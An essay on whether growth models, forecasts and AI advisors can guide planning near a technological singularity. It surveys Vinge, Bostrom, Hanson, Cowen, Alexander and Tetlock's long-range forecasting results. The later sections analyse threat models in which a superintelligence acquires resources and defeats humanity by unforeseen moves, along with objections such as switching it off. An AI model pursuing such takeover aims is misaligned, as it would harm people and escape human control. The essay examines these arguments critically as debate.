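# Can present-day models guide decisions as a technological singularity approaches?

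## What is a technological singularity, and what would it do to our models?

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that present models may no longer describe it. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued about the idea since the 1950s, and economists and AI companies joined them later. Governments, firms and households plan with growth models, forecasts and, increasingly, AI systems, all of which were made before any such period.

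Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the term its present sense. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

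Vinge based his case for speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, which tests every solution on living creatures. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace humans by a comparable margin, and they could also build successors smarter than themselves. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He didn't claim to have proved this, and he admitted to having "only analogies to point to" for what the world would look like a month or two later.

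The essay drew on two older remarks. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge suspected that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. The statistician I. J. Good came closer to Vinge's idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that somebody would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

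Writers on the subject often switch between four related terms that mean different things. *Transformative AI* is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Some of these could occur without others. A collection of narrow systems might transform the economy without AGI, and an AGI that cost more to run than a human staff might change little at first. An intelligence explosion could begin with systems that are good at AI research but mediocre at most other things, and it could stop before it produced a superintelligence.

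### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved, for example because its value goes to infinity. Whether a growing quantity reaches such a point depends on how strongly its growth rate increases with its size.

Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt) and the doubling time is constant. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years whether the account holds a thousand dollars or a billion, and the balance is finite on any given date.

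Growth can also rise more than proportionally with x, as in dx/dt = x². The solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), where the starting value fixes the date T. If T is year 10, x starts at 0.1 and takes five years to double. The next doubling takes two and a half years, and the one after that takes a year and a quarter. There are infinitely many doublings, but their durations (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …) add up to exactly ten years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts at the same value and also doubles in the first five years.

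| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 8.75 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 10 | no value | 0.40 |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first half of the period, and the exponential is slightly ahead at year 2.5. A statistician with noisy data from those five years would have trouble telling which process had produced them, and by the time the difference was clear, little time would remain to act on it.

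Economists usually write the general case as dA/dt = kA^r, where A stands for something like technology or AI capability. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord showed that growth can also fall between these two cases. For any growth rule dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and there is a singularity if that integral is finite. When f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord also considered the "generation time", which is how long it takes for one AI system to help produce the next. Unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement in each generation.

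Ord doubted that anyone working on such models expects the infinity to happen; they expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before the blow-up date. For example, several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted world population well, but Sandberg notes in *Models of Technological Singularity* that the observed numbers have departed from the curve since 1970.

Some growth theorists reject models that contain a blow-up because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible, and they choose equations that exclude it. In an earlier survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg argued that this is unwarranted, because a model can fit the present and near future well even if it stops applying later. Physicists kept Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity despite the singular points in their equations, and treated those points as the limits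 of the theories.

Sandberg seems right that the blow-up does not discredit the model. But the blow-up date, T, is at most a limit on how long the model can hold, not a forecast. If the model has been right so far, something outside it must take over before T. T can also vary greatly with the model's inputs, such as spending. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled a research community of humans and machines in which more researchers make the price of computing power fall faster, and the lower price helps pay for more machine researchers. Sandberg calculated the results assuming that computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years. The singularity came between four and five years after the arrival of near-human machines at one level of spending, about eleven years after it at a tenth of that level, and more than twenty-one years after it at a hundredth.

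Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that his use of "singularity" draws on mathematics for the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and on physics for the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, so that what lies beyond is less knowable. He never meant that anything would become infinite. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, objected to the milder word "horizon", which some people had proposed, because it sounded too much like earlier technological horizons, to which flexible human minds could adjust. He expected a change on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

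### Three claims under one name

A word with this history invites people to talk past each other. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's version examined properly. By his account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, 13 of them did, and Vinge replied. One of the 13 was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Bostrom's comment separated three things that people had been calling "the singularity":

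- **Verticality:** a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge appeared to believe all three, Bostrom observed, but had left it unclear which of them belonged to the definition.

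Fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability can each occur without the others. Software copies of human brains, which Hanson has analysed, could bring fast progress without superintelligence. Even if the copies were no cleverer than the originals, firms could multiply skilled workers as fast as they could obtain the hardware, and the economy would grow very quickly. Superintelligence could arrive without fast progress in what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, where human ability stays constant and machine ability rises at a steady rate until it passes the human level. Unpredictability doesn't require advanced machines. Kay Hamacher's model, which Sandberg also reviews, describes an ordinary market in which price and quantity keep adjusting to each other. For some supply and demand curves the adjustment is chaotic, so small errors about the present grow exponentially and forecasts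 become useless beyond a certain point.

Bostrom thought that very fast progress and superintelligence might both arrive without making the future unpredictable. He called unpredictability "a very strong claim", since it implies that we can't know what the later world will be like, not just that we don't know now. Vinge had written of "an opaque wall across the future", and several of the 1998 commenters disputed that idea.

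The distinction matters for planning because the three claims would affect models differently. An economic model contains estimated numbers, such as the rate of productivity growth, and structural assumptions that it takes as fixed, such as secure property or human control of firms. Very fast progress on its own would mostly affect the numbers. An estimate from the last decade would be out of date within a year, but economists could estimate it again if the data came in quickly enough, so "discarded" is too strong a word for this case. Superintelligence threatens the structural assumptions, because people might no longer manage firms or decide what to invest in, and new data would not correct a model that assumes they do. If the claim of unpredictability also held, nobody could write a replacement model.

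Sandberg's survey has a longer list, with nine meanings. Some concern growth: accelerating change, technology that speeds up the development of better technology, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time (which, he notes, few if any people find plausible). Others concern minds: an intelligence explosion, or simply the emergence of superintelligence. The list also includes the prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, and a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis occurs. The oddest entry is the inflexion point, when growth on an S-shaped curve begins to slow. Two people who agree that a singularity is near may therefore disagree about whether change will speed up or slow down. Sandberg found three main groupings, close to Bostrom's: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence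 explosion that leads to superintelligence.

The definition at the start of this section draws on each grouping but weakens the claim about prediction, saying only that present models *may* no longer describe the world. Whether any would fail, which ones, and for how long are empirical questions.

### What counts as a model

Like "singularity", the word "model" has several meanings. It can mean an economic model, which is a system of equations about output, wages and investment. It can mean a forecast or scenario, which is a statement about what will or could happen, often with dates and probabilities. Since the arrival of large language models, it can also mean an AI system, which people now consult for advice.

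Suppose a finance ministry has to set pension contributions for workers who are thirty today. Its economists run a growth model, somebody collects expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and an official asks an AI system to read the results and the forecasts and recommend a rate. The growth model, the forecasts and the AI system may each mislead the ministry, for largely unrelated reasons.

The growth model may assume that wages remain the main source of most people's income. If that stops being true, its answer can be worthless even if the arithmetic is correct. The forecasts may reach past their *forecast horizon*, the distance ahead beyond which forecasts do no better than a simple baseline such as "next year will be like this year". The AI system learned from records of the present world, so it may carry the same structural assumptions as the economists while sounding better informed,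 and the official may be unable to check its reasoning. The ministry can replace the AI system with a more capable one next year, but it can't replace a forecast it has already acted on. The AI system is also a product of the technology whose effects the ministry wants to foresee, so it may have a stake in the matter, unlike the growth model.

A *near-term model* here means a model built from present data and institutions and used for the period in which they still largely hold. Any of the ministry's tools can serve as one, but it is hard to know how long that period will last.

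### The advice under test

People who take the possibility of a singularity seriously often advise planners to use near-term models, acting on what present data and institutions support and revising as those change. They also advise against forecasting the world beyond the singularity, because nothing we know now applies beyond it.

Planners can follow both pieces of advice at once. The ministry could use its growth model for the next five budgets and publish no figure for 2060. If anything, the two support each other, because someone who declines to forecast past the singularity has only near-term models to guide decisions. The dispute is over what each piece of advice leaves out.

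The advice to rely on near-term models includes no way to tell when a model has stopped working. As the table shows, a process heading for a blow-up can look ordinary for half of its run. The advice also offers little help with decisions whose effects outlast the model, such as a pension promise to a thirty-year-old.

Present choices may shape the world after a singularity whether or not anybody forecasts it. Some choices lead to *lock-in*, meaning their effects become very hard to reverse. A planner who refuses to forecast still makes those choices, and makes them as if every option were equally good for the later world. Bostrom made a related argument against the strong form of unpredictability. Anyone who truly believed it, he argued, would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate what present actions would do. Vinge stopped short of the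 strong form. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote, though he added that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

Defenders of both pieces of advice respond with *deferral*, which means leaving the hard questions to later decision-makers, who will have better information and AI help. This works for decisions that leave those questions open until then, but some choices made today will close them.

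### Why the question is practical in late 2026

AI systems already do part of the work in Good's feedback loop. On 28 August 2026, Ord listed examples of AI speeding up AI research: systems that found better training algorithms, a faster way of multiplying matrices, AI help with writing the code for new AI systems (for which he cited the AI company Anthropic) and automated experiments. He reported that leading AI companies increasingly talk of giving AI systems more of the work of designing their successors, and that they both hope and fear this could radically accelerate progress. Because of his own mathematics, he is more cautious than some recent economic modellers about growth towards a vertical asymptote. The futurist Alexander Chislenko, another of the commenters on Vinge, raised a more general doubt in 1998. He pointed out that people had extrapolated population and then energy use,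 and that growth in both had slowed. They next extrapolated expansion into space, then moved on to computer memory and speed before that curve could slow too. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Planners face a difficulty even while this disagreement is unsettled, because a pension promise or a thirty-year bond that a government signs in 2026 will still bind it after 2030, the last year in Vinge's window.

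## Is the world after a singularity unknowable?

Vinge first ran into this problem as a young science fiction writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The natural sequel was a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. He tried something similar and sent it to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that any writer who imagines a mind greater than their own reaches a point where extrapolation breaks down. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety, opens with his account of the episode.

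His argument has five steps:

1. What happens in the world depends largely on what its most capable agents do.
2. To predict what those agents will do, you need a model of how they think.
3. After a singularity, the most capable agents will be far more intelligent than people.
4. People stand to such agents as goldfish stand to people, and a goldfish can't form a model of a person.
5. So people can't predict the world after a singularity.

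Vinge never put it in quite this form. In his 1993 essay, he used the phrase "opaque wall across the future" to describe what science-fiction writers had begun to feel. They used to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to an age they couldn't imagine. The goldfish comes from a 2008 interview, in which Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon (Orban, 2024, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*).

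The argument depends most on its fourth step. Vinge supported it by distinguishing weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human mind that runs faster, and he thought speed alone changes little, since a dog's mind that ran for a thousand subjective years would probably still not reach any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge expected such minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, so that pieces of a self could copy themselves and merge, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. People explain one another's behaviour through interests, promises and loyalties. These explanations assume that each body has one lasting mind, and they would fail if that assumption were false.

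Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and now one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, added another reason in the 1998 symposium. He argued that people who imagine the world after a singularity unknowingly carry over assumptions that come from evolution, everyday physics and contests between mortals of similar ability. He proposed testing an argument about that world by whether it could be programmed into an AI that starts with no assumptions. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question.

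### A wall or a fog

Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy, which ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no mind can understand anything much higher up. He thought that understanding depends on whether a mind can handle abstractions and on how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish appear to lack abstract thought, while people have it and can also draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, which deal with minds very unlike their own. He noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. When a problem is too hard for one person to understand, a group can do better, as groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He therefore saw no wall blocking our view of the future, and wrote that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

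Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in this sense, the gap between them and a greater mind is like the gap between an old PC and a new one, which is much smaller than the gap between a wristwatch and any computer.

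Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to think that people could understand a greater mind in general terms, but planners also need to predict specific outcomes. A biologist who understands natural selection still can't say which species will live on an island in a million years. Sullivan's argument also requires that people have enough time, which is a major limitation. If a machine reaches a decision in a day and a thousand people need a year to follow its reasoning, they will have to live with the decision long before they understand it.

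The symposium continued for two weeks on an email list, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with Vinge and one another. Hal Finney, a programmer, took up the analogy with animals. He wrote that insects don't understand anything in the human sense, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, which should be judged by whether it works on people at the level of detail the insect needs. By that test insects do reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which keeps some out of nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. Finney inferred that people could draw simple conclusions about the behavior of far greater minds without understanding their thoughts.

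Finney's example is less reassuring than he suggested. A butterfly's instincts respond to an approaching hand but not to an insecticide factory or a decision to plough up the meadow, which matter far more to butterflies than nets do. Those instincts also evolved over countless generations, as insects with worse instincts died. People facing superintelligence for the first time would have no such history to draw on.

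In his written response, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and defended the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version, but he had come to find another picture plausible. In it, the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person and draws on vast unconscious machinery, so it looks from outside like someone with extraordinary intuition. Hanson replied on the list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked to use the word.

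People might also change during the transition, which could make the world after it intelligible to them. Vinge told Orban that in 1982 the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything he said except the name "singularity". Moravec said that anyone who took part in the transition would find it smooth, and that he meant to "ride that curve". Vinge accepted that unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. This is little help to planners, because a ministry setting pension contributions in 2026 has to rely on its staff's current intelligence.

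Other critics worried about how the claim affects people who believe it. Sandberg complained that many discussions end by saying that nobody can predict anything about the later world, which stops inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does. Similarly, Bostrom pointed out that a thorough sceptic would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Neither complaint is evidence against the wall. If the wall exists, inquiry ought to stop there, however unwelcome that is. But the complaints do highlight that almost nobody, including Vinge, acts as if they believed in it. Vinge wrote that speculating about superhumans was fun, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

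### Markets and the weather

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also commented in 1998, suggested that we don't need to know much about a future for it to count as predictable. It is predictable to the extent that we have grounds for thinking some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made him a strong favourite.

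Hanson invited the computer scientist Nick Szabo to the symposium. Szabo didn't comment there, but he later raised the opposite difficulty on his blog. He argued that if a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market and most of the weather are rolling singularities too. Futurists are already notoriously bad at prediction, so he questioned what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

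One of his readers answered that people can predict a good deal about both the stock market and the climate. Stocks have tended to rise over the long run, with more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce. Climate scientists argue about whether the world will warm by one degree or five, not a million. But the same reader wrote that we don't know whether there will be any humans after a singularity.

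The reader's argument is stronger than Szabo's. An investor who can't predict next month's share price still knows that there will be a share price, in a currency, on an exchange that enforces contracts. Because the market's structure is stable, the investor can use past data to estimate how uncertain the price is. After a singularity the exchange itself might be gone, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of that from past prices. Szabo does have a point against people who treat any unpredictability as a sign of something unprecedented, since most decisions have always depended on things that nobody could foresee. People coped by diversifying and keeping reserves, but those methods work only while the structure they depend on remains in place.

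### Physics, competition and the builders' values

Physical limits are the safest thing to predict, since greater intelligence doesn't change them. Nielsen's favourite example was the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved it in 1982 from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore establish limits on machines nobody has yet imagined, and there may be many more to find in known physics.

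Szabo derived a limit on growth from the speed of light. Information processing needs particles, and a civilisation expanding in all directions at light speed reaches a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time t. The matter within reach therefore grows at most as t³, which is a growth rate of 3/t. After a hundred years the territory would be growing by 3% a year, and after a thousand years by 0.3%. Exponential growth at any fixed rate would eventually outpace this supply of matter. The limit doesn't help anyone plan, because the matter already within reach could support so much more computing than people now do that growth could continue through a great many doublings first.

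Physics rules some things out, but planners mostly want to know about property, wages and governments. Asked whether we could say much about how social and economic institutions would evolve, Nielsen wrote, "I'm not sure", and observed that forecasting them is hard even within our own society.

Economics might get further if many agents compete. Agents that waste resources lose ground to agents that don't, so an observer could predict some of their behaviour without knowing how they think. Bostrom accepted that competition would make some behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might not be several independent agents. Hanson has used such reasoning to build a detailed account of a later economy. His critics questioned only the premises. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) praised one of Hanson's papers as well reasoned but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported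 assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be organised and what would motivate it. Yudkowsky asked whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent.

Bostrom's own proposal, the *track hypothesis*, is that history will enter one of a small number of "tracks" and follow it to an end state. The hypothesis doesn't depend on competition. A superintelligence, he reasoned, would have technology advanced enough to make the world match its values closely. He expected it to keep its most fundamental values, because intelligence alone doesn't give a mind a reason to adopt new ones. Those values would come from the people who built it, unless they made a serious mistake. One could therefore list the values that the most influential people might plausibly hold at about the time of the first superintelligence. Each value has a corresponding end state, the arrangement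 of matter that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours.

If he is right, the far future depends largely on who builds superintelligence in the near future and what those people want. Planners can gather evidence on both questions today and may be able to influence the answers.

The hypothesis depends heavily on the clause about mistakes. Bostrom treated a superintelligence with unintended values as an accident, and his example was one whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into park benches. If builders can't reliably choose what their systems value, every goal that might arise by accident adds a possible end state, and the list is no longer short. A bargain between several builders with different values would also make the list less definite. Bostrom recognized that even knowing the winning value might not reveal much about the end state. If the value were pleasure,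 for example, nobody knows what physical structure would produce the most of it. The hypothesis also gives no dates, so nobody can use it to predict whether a thirty-year bond will mature before the end state arrives.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A strong chess program will beat almost anyone. Its opponents can be sure of this without being able to predict its moves, and if they could predict every move, they would play as well as it does. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses Garry Kasparov to examine what such a belief is about. A weak player would make the same guess about Kasparov's next move as about a lesser grandmaster's, so the belief that Kasparov is better must be about who will win rather than about the next move.

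A thought experiment on Arbital makes this precise. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Kasparov in 1997, has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random from your probabilities. Your forecasts for the two players are identical on every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you had seen and your prospects get worse, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

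The forecasts of the result differ because you know how each player chooses its moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it searched for ones that lead to a win.

Things without minds can also have predictable totals and unpredictable steps. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but ten thousand tosses will come out close to half heads because independent errors cancel out. The chess program is predictable for a different reason. It responds to whatever its opponent tries, so the forecast holds even under deliberate interference.

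Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue goals that leave no place for people, and that people would lose the resulting conflict, though nobody can say how. The book includes a story of how it might happen, but only as an example. When the host of a TED event asked Yudkowsky for such a story in 2023, he began with the chess program and then imagined sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. The people who built it would be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the law relating pressure to temperature. A superintelligence might likewise use rules that its opponents haven't discovered.

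This position is much more confident than "Mu". In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether singularities upgrade mortal races or take them apart for spare atoms. The new confidence comes from a claim about goals, and chess is a poor guide to whether that claim is true.

Chess has a fixed goal that both players know, whereas no rule book states what a future AI system will want. Defenders of the analogy reply that some strategies serve almost any goal. Arbital describes a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could still tell that it was moving electricity efficiently. By the same logic, a superintelligence would probably want energy and materials whatever else it wanted. This is a fair reason to expect it to acquire resources, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want all of them, or that taking them from people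 would use fewer resources than trading for them.

Chess also forces conflict, since one side's win is the other's loss. Nielsen pointed out that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly aren't competing for the same thing.

Fixed rules also limit what a stronger chess player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't overturn the board. Outside chess, the stronger side may have moves that nobody has thought of, but the weaker side may be able to switch it off. The two sides may also start with unequal resources. The philosopher Max More argued in the symposium that a lone superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation to change the world, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

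A review of the book on the legal-affairs site Lawfare found its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The chess comparison bears only on who would win. It supports a conditional forecast: if a far more capable agent wants something incompatible with human survival and has the means to act, people should expect to lose, even if they can counter every attack they can think of. Estimating how likely those conditions are requires other evidence.

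### What follows from not knowing

If the sceptics are largely right that nobody can say much about the world after a singularity, people still have to decide what to do. The economist Tyler Cowen addressed this problem on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which meant treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including those in which AI kills everyone. He argued that people who talk themselves into fearing AI are also talking themselves into the illusion that the future is predictable, when nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen what printing would do. He added that his readers had lived through an unusually calm period, with American dominance and little radical technological change, and that this period was ending whatever anyone decided about AI. Since change was coming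 anyway, he thought people should go ahead with AI and gain what they could from it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days and called the error he saw in this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, the situation would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander also distrusted appeals to history, because the estimated risk depends on which events are counted. Counting major inventions, none of which has killed humanity, suggests a risk near zero, while counting the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor suggests a much higher one. He held that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that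 anyone who prefers another number needs a specific argument for it.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but his 50% is harder to defend because it depends on how the outcomes are divided. If they are survival and extinction, equal probabilities give extinction 50%. Dividing survival into flourishing, stagnation and subjugation lowers that to 25%, though nothing about the world has changed. Cowen's formula has a similar flaw. A hundred mutually exclusive routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.5%, are individually unlikely but together make the chance of disaster 50%. The many routes to a good outcome add up in the same way. Whether a scenario counts as unlikely depends on how specific its description is, so agnosticism about individual scenarios doesn't determine the total probability of a good or bad outcome.

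For some decisions the total hardly matters. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100 is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%, and an agnostic can't insist that it is lower. But this assumes the precaution would work, and Cowen's best argument is that, if the future is as opaque as he believes, nobody can be sure that slowing AI down would make it safer instead of handing the lead to less careful developers. The same agnosticism applies equally to going ahead. Cowen's recommendation to go ahead relied on a forecast that the calm period would end anyway, which he drew from history just as the people he criticised drew theirs.

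Cowen and Alexander therefore disagree less about how much anyone knows than about who has the burden of proof. Cowen wants those who predict disaster to prove their case before anyone stops, while Alexander wants those who predict safety to prove theirs. Both sides face the same uncertainty, so it can't settle which of them is right.

### A random place in today's world

A 2026 argument draws a political conclusion from radical uncertainty, starting with an analogy to travel. Someone who walks in a random direction can expect tomorrow's surroundings to resemble today's, while someone who flies in a random direction should expect something closer to the average of the whole Earth. Similarly, the more change people expect from AI, the less they can infer about their future position from their present one. An American with a good salary should shift their expectations first towards the American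 median, which the argument puts at about $30,000 a year per person after tax, and then towards a world median of about $3,500.

The second half of the argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. Rawls held that the society they would choose is the just one. People who expect AI to reshuffle incomes and the power of nations are partly in this position in real life, so self-interest gives them a reason to prefer institutions that treat the worst-off well. This reason gets stronger as the expected change gets larger, and it doesn't depend on a full singularity. The obvious objection is that the rich may simply get richer, in which case they aren't behind any veil. According to the argument, this possibility weakens the case, but there would probably still be considerable turnover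 because wages, houses and individual shares would all be repriced.

A random place in today's world may not be a sound default, because choosing it means assuming that AI will change who occupies which place but leave the places themselves as they are. The air traveller can use the average of the Earth because the Earth doesn't change during the flight. But if AI changes the world enough to separate people from their present incomes, it will probably also change what incomes there are. Today's income distribution is therefore a near-term model like any other, and a world median from the 2020s could be far too low or far too high.

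The choice of comparison group is just as arbitrary. The American median is more than eight times the world median. The argument then extends to everyone who has ever lived, most of whom were poorer than the median person today, and then to all animals, most of which compete for bare subsistence. Each wider group gives a grimmer expectation, and uncertainty alone doesn't determine which group to use.

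Great change also would not by itself make the present irrelevant. Land titles, shares, citizenship and savings are claims on the future, and their owners' positions would become random only if those claims failed. They may well fail, but that needs a separate argument. A single expected figure can also mislead. Someone who earns $80,000 and thinks they are equally likely to keep that income or fall to $3,500 has an average expectation of $41,750, which they would receive in neither case. A household that budgeted for the average would be badly prepared for the fall. It would do better to keep its present income as one case, plan separately for a severe loss, and treat the odds between them as unknown.

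The appeal to Rawls needs care for a related reason. The people behind his veil of ignorance don't know their own places in society, but they do know the general facts of economics and psychology, so they can work out how different institutions would treat the worst-off. After a singularity, those facts might be out of date. For example, a promise of a basic income funded by taxes on wages protects nobody if wages disappear. Rawls also didn't let the people behind the veil assume they were equally likely to end up in any place. The economist John Harsanyi did make that assumption, and concluded that people would choose the society with the highest average welfare, which can be much less equal than the one Rawls had in mind.

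The argument from self-interest still works without the random draw. Strangers will insure one another's houses because none of them knows whose will burn. Owners of shares in AI companies, homeowners and people who live on a salary could make a similar bargain today, while each group still has some reason to fear that it will lose. Once the losses have happened, the winners will have no selfish reason to join.

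## How far ahead have forecasts held up?

People who want to strike such a bargain in time need to know roughly how far ahead anyone can forecast. The evidence is thin because a twenty-five-year forecast takes twenty-five years to grade. Plenty of old forecasts survive, but many are hard to use. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explains that forecasters often worded their claims too loosely for anyone to mark them right or wrong. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant statistics.

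### Experts at five, ten and twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 specialists to put probabilities on political and economic events, mostly one to five years away, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The specialists struggled to beat informed people from other fields and, on matters such as changes of leader, a rule that projected past frequencies forward. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, faster on some subjects than others. The main study provided no evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

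Tetlock had also asked small groups a few longer-range questions, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded the forecasts. Thirteen people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 had given probabilities for the next five, ten and twenty-five years. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged forty possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country.

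The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that gives every country the average frequency of change over the period. This rule relies on hindsight, since nobody knew those frequencies in 1988 or 1997.

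| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average-rate rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: average-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters still beat the rule at twenty-five years. The nuclear specialists did so comfortably, giving an average probability of 72% to the changes that occurred and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions, and the lead over the rule was small by twenty-five years. When the researchers extended the trend, they found that just after fifty years the border forecasts would be no more accurate than answering 50% to every question.

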